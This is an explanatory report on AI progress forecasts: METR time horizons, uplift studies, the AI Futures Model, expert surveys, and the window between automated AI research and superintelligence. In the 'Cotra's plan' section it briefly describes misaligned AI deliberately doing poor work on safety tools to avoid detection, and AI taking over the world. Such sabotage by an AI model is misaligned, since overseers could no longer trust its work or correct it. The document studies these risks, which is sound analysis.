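METR says that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and expects the same of higher success rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Fitting the formula to GPT-5's two scores gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. This estimate is unreliable because it comes from the part of the curve where METR has least confidence. But a tool that has to be as reliable as the guardian-angel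 adviser could arrive years later than a graph of 50% horizons suggests.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that claims about how fast AI improves require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another while distorting how much better it is.

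Time horizons are easier to interpret than most scores because they are measured in hours of human work. But equal multiples of human time need not be equally hard steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

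GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes on METR's revised tasks, so models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. That may explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2023. Fithian found a nearly straight relationship above 30 minutes, where all the growth since March 2025 has taken place. But 27 hours is close to the edge of the data, and a work-year is far beyond it.

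Lewis's argument weakens the reasons for expecting the trend to continue. People can still extrapolate it, because a regular pattern can continue even if its units have no deeper meaning. But the argument also means that they can't infer from six more doublings how much more useful the models will be.

### What developers gain

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools help experienced open-source developers get more done. The tools slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, even though the best models then had time horizons of about an hour. The developers had context on their projects that the models lacked, which fits METR's warning that its horizons describe work by newcomers.

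METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), covered December 2025 to February 2026 and, unlike the earlier study, reported that newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. But METR no longer trusted the trial's design. Some developers had refused to take part or had held back certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to do it without AI, which made the measured benefit too small. Others now ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task no longer reflected their output.

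Giving every participant the same job avoids the problem of missing jobs. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

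This pilot used a single task that a computer can score. It compared two models with each other, so it does not show how much either one helps compared with working alone. A faster programmer also does not speed up a company's whole research programme by the same amount, because experiments still take time to run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the speed-up of the whole programme, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name that assessment as the biggest single reason for their latest change of forecast.

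### From software to advice

METR's main tasks barely test the skills that a forecaster, mediator or adviser needs. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a model's horizon for advising were a hundredth of its horizon for software and grew at the same rate, advising would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at 3.6 months per doubling and nearly four years at seven months. Advising could also be ahead of software, and we can't tell which from the software trend alone.

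There is reason to expect AI to lag behind at strategic advice. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The success of strategic advice is often both ill-defined and slow to confirm.

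Length is also a poor guide to how hard it is to give good advice. A longer programming task usually contains more steps that can go wrong, but an official might spend an afternoon or a year deciding whether to sign a treaty and be mistaken either way, and nobody may ever learn which answer was right. Without an agreed human completion time or a test of success, METR cannot fit its curve to such decisions. An adviser also needs to know the people involved in a dispute and its history, while METR designs its tasks so that neither humans nor models need such background.

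Some epistemic tools, however, may not need a long time horizon. Checking 300 of a politician's statements is 300 short tasks by METR's definition, and a model with a horizon of an hour or two might manage most of them. But a tool that got each one right 80% of the time would still publish about 60 wrong verdicts. The date when tools like this become useful therefore depends on when models are reliable enough at short tasks, rather than on when they reach a work-month horizon.

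METR has begun to test judgement more directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its own researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than humans did. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Presumably an evaluation can clear METR's bar even if its staff wouldn't use it.

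Both tasks concern AI research or philosophy, so they are only loosely related to advising a government. Two ratings a year apart show improvement but don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify.

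## What dates do models, surveys and forecasters give, and how far can they be trusted?

A forecaster who uses METR's trend to date a milestone has to decide what task length the milestone requires and whether the trend will last until AI reaches it. Well-informed people make these judgements very differently. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027, while a panel of experts had said in the spring that AI able to outdo most professionals would probably come around 2050.

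### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, is centered on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model uses projections of the leading company's chips and staff to calculate how much research the company gets done and how fast its software improves. It then uses METR's measurements to match each level of effective compute to a time horizon. The forecaster sets the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and the model predicts that this AI, the Automated Coder, will arrive when effective compute reaches the matching level.

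The model varies the growth rate in METR's trend, although extending the trend in a straight line would also give a date. Growth slows when chips, money or recruits run short. It speeds up as AI takes over coding, because the company can run its experiments faster, though a shortage of computing power limits the gain. By default, each doubling of the horizon is also easier than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The modelers chose this default because they expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, and they think no finite horizon describes such an AI.

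After the Automated Coder, the model tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI that matches the best human researcher at this counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher and can do AI research without any people. Further gains lead to top-expert-dominating AI and then to superintelligence, so an error in the Automated Coder's date carries over to all the later dates.

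Only some of the model's inputs come from data. The forecasters guess the rest, run many simulations with different values, and adjust the result by intuition. Eli Lifland's simulations had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder milestone. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of the milestone coming by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it coming after 2085.

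The required horizon is one of the weakest guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at three years of human work, at 80% success. Lifland put it at about 125 years, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post. The two figures are 5.4 doublings apart. Both forecasters assumed at the time that a doubling took 5.5 months. If that rate held constant, 5.4 doublings would take about two and a half years, which is roughly the gap between their medians.

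The other doubtful guess is that doublings get easier. Another reader, a physicist, objected that an AI could be far better than any programmer and still have a finite horizon. Chess engines beat every grandmaster, but they don't solve infinitely long puzzles. A third reader replied that AI might be able to do things people never could, just as people can do things a field mouse never could. Kokotajlo agreed that it was also reasonable to assume a steady exponential and a lower required horizon. Assuming steady doublings and changing nothing else made Kokotajlo's own date five years later, 2034. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing this one setting could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

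### Three revisions in 2026

In April the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved forward by about a year and a half. METR's revised tasks and the newest models had shown faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo now assumed a doubling time of four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

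By August the group had found inputs that it liked better. One was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the part that grows is the uplift minus one. If that part doubles every *d* months, and the uplift is *u* today, the Automated Coder arrives after

*d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))* months,

where *U* is the uplift at that milestone. According to the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20. These give 21 months, or about May 2028.

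The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. In a survey that spring, Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4, which would give a date of September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from the METR trial that METR no longer trusted, which would give spring 2030. The growth rate is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change of method.

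The other new input was revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability, and the authors extended that relationship to the revenue they thought a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Each author then took a weighted mixture of the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the settings for all three and used the same projections of computing power. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, though Lifland had seen some of them, and they admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

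A third author, Brendan Halstead, moved the model's results towards later dates, partly because the inputs are uncertain. With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

The November update changed the forecasts much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. In November all the authors thought it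 would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

This is a large change to base mainly on one estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion. Still, progress at a company already using AI for research is more direct evidence about automated research than scores on separate programming tasks are.

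### A model with eight settings

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a simpler model with eight parameters to test whether the conclusions still held, and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It leaves out time horizons and research taste and tracks only *f*, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much work into each remaining one, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as much. In general, labour *L* counts as *L/(1 − f)*, and the output of research is

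*R = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ*

where *C* is computing power, and the exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power each contribute. Research improves the software, better software raises *f*, and a higher *f* speeds up research. Kwa's ranges imply a value of *α* between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, a hundredfold increase in labour would therefore produce only about 1.6 to 5 times as much research from the same computers.

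The fraction *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute, depending on how steep the curve is. Going from 50% to 99% then takes between roughly a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase. At the model's starting growth rate of about 13-fold a year, that would take less than three years on the steepest curve and about seven and a half on the shallowest.

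The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032, even though Kwa deliberately made several assumptions that delay it, such as that doublings never get easier and that AI never automates the last of the tasks. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. But the exercise took about 15 hours, the settings were mostly educated guesses, and Kwa saw no practical way to test the model on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The model is evidence that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't depend on the most contested parts of the AI Futures Model. But it has the same general design as that model, so it can't show whether the design is right.

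### Panels, markets and individuals

The broadest survey of opinion gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions). In April and May 2026 it asked about a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does come this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, with experts giving a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

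Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecast becomes about 20% by 2039 and 50% by the late 2050s.

Prediction markets gave dates closer to the modellers'. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. The term loosely means AI that can do almost everything.

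Some individuals' forecasts have become much shorter since the panel answered. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In three years it went from unreliable addition to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the subject. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, many of which a program can test, whereas mathematicians want new concepts and understanding.

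Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This argument is reasonable for AI research, where success is fairly easy to measure, but weaker for "every field", which includes diplomacy and strategy. A reader quoted in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, uses AI at work every day and reports seeing nothing of the kind. Patel has long argued that today's models are less productive in ordinary jobs because they lack basic learning abilities, so the forecast depends on automated research removing that weakness.

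Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that step. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published two weeks later (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In such an event, AI keeps making AI research more productive with a fixed stock of computers, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Kokotajlo also thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

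| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus and Manifold aggregate | December 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 |
| METR (Kwa's model) | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
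| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

### Why the dates are decades apart

Part of the gap comes from differences between the milestones. A company could automate its own research years before anyone sold an affordable AI that beat good lawyers, teachers and accountants at nearly all their desk work, and the panel would still have to agree that this had happened. The same experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture or even the rise of humans, but only about a 20% chance that the panel's milestone would be met by 2039. Many of them therefore seem to think AI could transform the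 world without meeting that milestone.

Wording alone can also move answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should not come 69 years after the first. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* survey, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a question that made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 with no option for "none of these".

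Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between the dates, because Patel's date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's even though his milestone is at least as demanding in most respects. People also disagree about whether automated research would speed itself up. Kokotajlo expects that soon after automated research begins, it will overcome AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect the speed-up to continue for long with fixed computing power and little new data from the world. If Erdil is right, research could be largely automated in 2028, and most other work could still take another decade or more to automate.

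Forecasters also start from different comparisons. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, growing about fourfold a year, and that at this rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Someone who starts from past industries would point out, as the group acknowledged, that every fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend goes back to 2019, so by this rule it would continue until about 2033. The rule supports using the trend to forecast the Automated Coder, but gives much less support for later dates.

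A smaller difference is that the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, whereas the panel had to allow for regulation, wars and recessions. Another is that the panel answered before the mathematical results and the METR assessment that changed other people's minds that autumn. The panel might give earlier dates now, though its members change their views slowly. Over the nine months to May 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

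### Past forecasts and results

AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario after the first year. For each measurable prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, and it reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, its estimate was 70% to 90%. It calculated that at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

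The average combines errors in both directions. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The leading company's annual revenue reached $18 billion in the scenario, while OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. The grade also depends on the averaging method. Taking every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. For METR's time horizons, progress was at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the trajectory the group's model produced, and 66% when compared with the one the group published, which contained an error.

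The *AI 2027* scenario was faster than its authors' own median forecasts, so if AI progress falls behind it, those forecasts have missed by less than it seems. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents made similar mistakes about 2025. They expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the result was 81%, and they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. People who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey may have put too much weight on benchmarks and too little on how much customers would pay.

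General forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, but this happened in about a year. Experts who thought it might happen that soon would presumably have given a much higher chance of it happening by 2040, though the outcome doesn't show that 60% was too low.

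The median expert on the spring 2026 panel expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November, METR reported a 27-hour horizon at 50% success. That corresponds to about five hours at 80% if the gap between the two is as wide as it was for GPT-5, although METR used different tasks by then.

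On these short-range questions, progress was usually slower than *AI 2027* predicted and faster than the panels expected. That doesn't show that the milestones will also fall in between, around the mid-2030s. Most of the panels' surprises came from mathematics and software, where progress has been fastest, and nobody has a comparable record on whether AI can do the whole job of a civil servant or a mediator. Predictions of a single event are also hard to learn from. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so we can't tell from the record whether they were overconfident. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027, finds three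 predictions on track, one wrong and four impossible to judge yet.

There is even less evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. The AI Futures Project credits early predictions based on the brain's computing power. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has named 2029 since 1999. These dates look much more plausible now than they did twenty years ago, but nobody can check them yet. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who used the same approach, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010 and later changed this to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 version of the approach had a median of 2050, and a later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. With updated data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

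The models' history is another reason for caution. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, the date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. New data explained little of the change. The old model ignored that software improvements become harder to find, left out the computing power that experiments need, and contained a bug. An outsider could not have found these problems from the width of the old model's forecast, because a model's simulations vary only the things its builders thought of.

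### Planning with a range of dates

Suppose a forecasting service for ministries needs three years to build and win users, and has to be in use before the Automated Coder arrives. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for that arrival was mid-2032, so a team that started in mid-2029 would have a 50% chance of being late. To cut the risk to 10%, the service would have to be ready by mid-2027. The team would have had to start in mid-2024, a year and a half before Lifland made the forecast.

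Someone who trusts the panel can wait much longer. The panel gives a 20% chance of its milestone by 2039, so a team that started in 2036 would have an 80% chance of being in time. Most people can't be sure whom to trust, and averaging the medians is a poor way to handle that uncertainty. An official who thinks the panel is three times as likely to be right as Kokotajlo would have a combined median somewhere in the 2040s. Yet Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, so the official should give that at least a one-in-eight chance. Erdil, whose median is 2040, gives it about 20%.

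Whether waiting is safe depends on these early probabilities, but some of them don't affect when a particular project should start. If the team starts in December 2026, the service will be ready in December 2029, and if the team waits two years, the service will be ready in December 2031. Waiting affects whether the service is in time only if the decision falls between those dates, because with either start date the service would be late for an earlier decision and in time for a later one. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance that the decision falls between those dates, multiplied by the value of having the service in time, exceeds the money that waiting would save.

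A very early forecast can therefore be a reason against a slow project as well as against waiting. Given Halstead's 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030, a three-year service started now would probably not be ready before that milestone. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast that leaves even less time. In it Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Anyone who takes that chance seriously should spend at least part of their effort on getting existing tools to officials within months.

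## How much time would there be between automated AI research and superintelligence?

A tool that arrives too late for the automation of AI research could still be in time for later decisions, unless AI becomes too powerful to steer almost immediately afterward. Estimates of the time between automated AI research and superintelligence range from a few months to more than a decade.

### Cotra's plan

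Ajeya Cotra calls this window "crunch time", and described a plan for using it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. A company whose AI has automated AI research would have a huge supply of skilled labour, and by default would put nearly all of it into building better AI. Cotra wants companies to use much of that labour for protection instead. AI systems would help keep the next generation of AI honest and steerable, patch security holes before attackers find them, and speed up defences against new diseases. They would also help people find out what is true, negotiate, and agree on policies that many of them like. According to Cotra, the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain some version of this idea.

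The plan needs a window of at least six months to a year, even without a drastic slowdown. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. Companies and governments also have to anticipate the window, and the AI has to be useful for more than AI research. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which AI systems are brilliant at improving AI and bad at everything else. They might work for months without helping with diplomacy or disease, then find a training method that quickly leads to general superintelligence. In most cases, though, a company could tell its AI researchers to work on the skills its AI lacks, so AI advisers might improve a great deal once the window opens.

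Cotra's default guess is about 12 months from automated research to a superintelligence that could easily take over the world, which she considers too little time to prepare fully. More AI labour would not speed up all of the work. American and Chinese officials would still have to meet, reach an agreement and ratify it. A hard theoretical problem may need several insights that build on one another, and a hundred AI systems working in parallel can't skip any of them.

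Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies never redirect the labour. They have made no firm promises about how much of it will go to safety, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might assign only 100 to safety. A law could require companies to use half their computing power for safety, but regulators would need deep technical knowledge to judge what counts. A contract among the companies might break antitrust law. Cotra would prefer companies to raise the share steadily beforehand, so they don't have to make a sudden shift.

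Misaligned AI could also sabotage the plan. Cotra points out that it would have a motive to do poor work on tools for better reasoning, because people who reason better might realise that it is misaligned. People can check its work, but checking everything uses up the time before superintelligence, and checking too little gives the AI a chance to take over.

### Can better software keep AI accelerating?

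The length of the window depends largely on whether AI could keep speeding up its own research using the chips a company already has. Making more chips takes factories, machines and raw materials, and Cotra expects AI to automate that production after it automates AI research.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how Forethought and others approach this. Their models depend on a number called *r*:

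*r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research*

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a company needs less computing power to reach the same performance. If doubling research inputs doubles efficiency, *r* is 1.

Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles how much research the same chips can do. But improvements also become harder to find. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical company whose first doubling after automation takes one month.

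| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 2 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 85 years |

Davidson's chart looks similar. When *r* is above 1, progress shoots upward between five and eight months after automation, and when *r* is below 1, it fizzles. Neither calculation is a forecast, because nobody knows how large a gain separates automated research from superintelligence. But the table shows that people may not have much time even if *r* is slightly below 1. At 0.8, there is no explosion in the technical sense, yet a thousandfold gain still takes only two years.

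Companies could estimate *r* from their records, but the estimate might be too high because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much computing power four times as efficient. A company that discovers the technique and then trains much bigger models will record the larger gain. In an explosion driven by software alone, training runs would hardly grow, so the company would get only the smaller gain.

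Davidson thinks this error is minor, because companies probably compare models made only a few months or a year apart. Suppose a 2026 model uses three times the computing power of the 2025 model, and the old algorithms would have needed ten times as much to match it. The company would record a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, but the gain might have been only 2.5-fold at the 2025 level of computing power. With these invented figures, the growth rate, and therefore *r*, falls by about a quarter. That hardly matters if *r* is 2, but it would lower an *r* of 1.3 to just under 1. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

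Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether the time it takes to train a new system could be another bottleneck. If each training run took three months, a company could produce at most four successive generations a year, however good its AI researchers were.

### How much do experiments slow research down?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

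*labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45*

where the computing power is what the company uses for research. If AI multiplied research labour by 100 and the computers stayed the same, software would improve about 12.6 times as fast. In Thomas Kwa's simpler model from early 2026, the same increase in labour speeds research up by only 1.6 to 5 times.

Suppose superintelligence requires ten years of software progress at the pace of human researchers. It would take about nine and a half months at 12.6 times that pace, two years at 5 times, and more than six years at 1.6 times. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the extra labour that each improvement brings, but they show how much the time depends on the exponent for labour, which nobody has measured well.

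Scarce computing power also makes an explosion less likely. Suppose people measure *r* while labour and computing power are both growing. If computing power then stops growing, an explosion requires *r* to exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent. With Greenblatt's formula, the threshold rises from 1 to about 1.8, so some values in the table that lead to an explosion would instead lead to a fizzle.

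### What Anthropic's speed-up can show

The best evidence on these questions comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The rise suggests that the window may be approaching quickly. But the estimate covers Claude's share of the work and not the speed of progress, so it can't show how long the window would last.

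For its assessment that autumn, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that growth on a capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as over the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

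Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's rate of progress. If computing power for training is growing no faster than before, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, labour must have increased by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase by now at roughly 10 times, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

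Cotra argues that if this acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That year starts in November 2026 and includes the time needed to automate AI research, so the window between automated AI research and superintelligence would be shorter.

Estimates from before METR's assessment were much lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that AI had made researchers only about 1.55 times as productive, and calculated that even a fourfold gain would speed up progress by just 1.75 times. Kwa (2026) inferred in July that researchers' output had more than doubled, because Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. That inference assumes that each line is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree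 with the conclusion.

The 26% figure is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain. In Kwa's simpler model, automating 26% of the tasks multiplies labour by only 1.35, and a tenfold gain requires automating 90%. Both figures could still be right, since AI can greatly speed up work that people lead. Otherwise, Cotra's estimate is too high or something besides AI labour is causing much of the acceleration.

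Tadepalli thinks the missing factor is computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computers, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the computers that train finished models are separate from those used to test ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, making software improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times as much labour if computing power for research grows as usual, but only three times as much if that computing power is also double what it would otherwise have been.

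Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the argument. The answer affects how long the window would be. A company can buy more computers over a year, but it can't keep multiplying them from month to month during an intelligence explosion. The more Anthropic's acceleration depends on extra computers, the weaker the case that software alone could sustain it.

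A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as others. Reasoning models were already common by the end of METR's comparison period in October 2025, so they probably explain only part of what METR found.

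In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence that software is important. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) observed that "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more.

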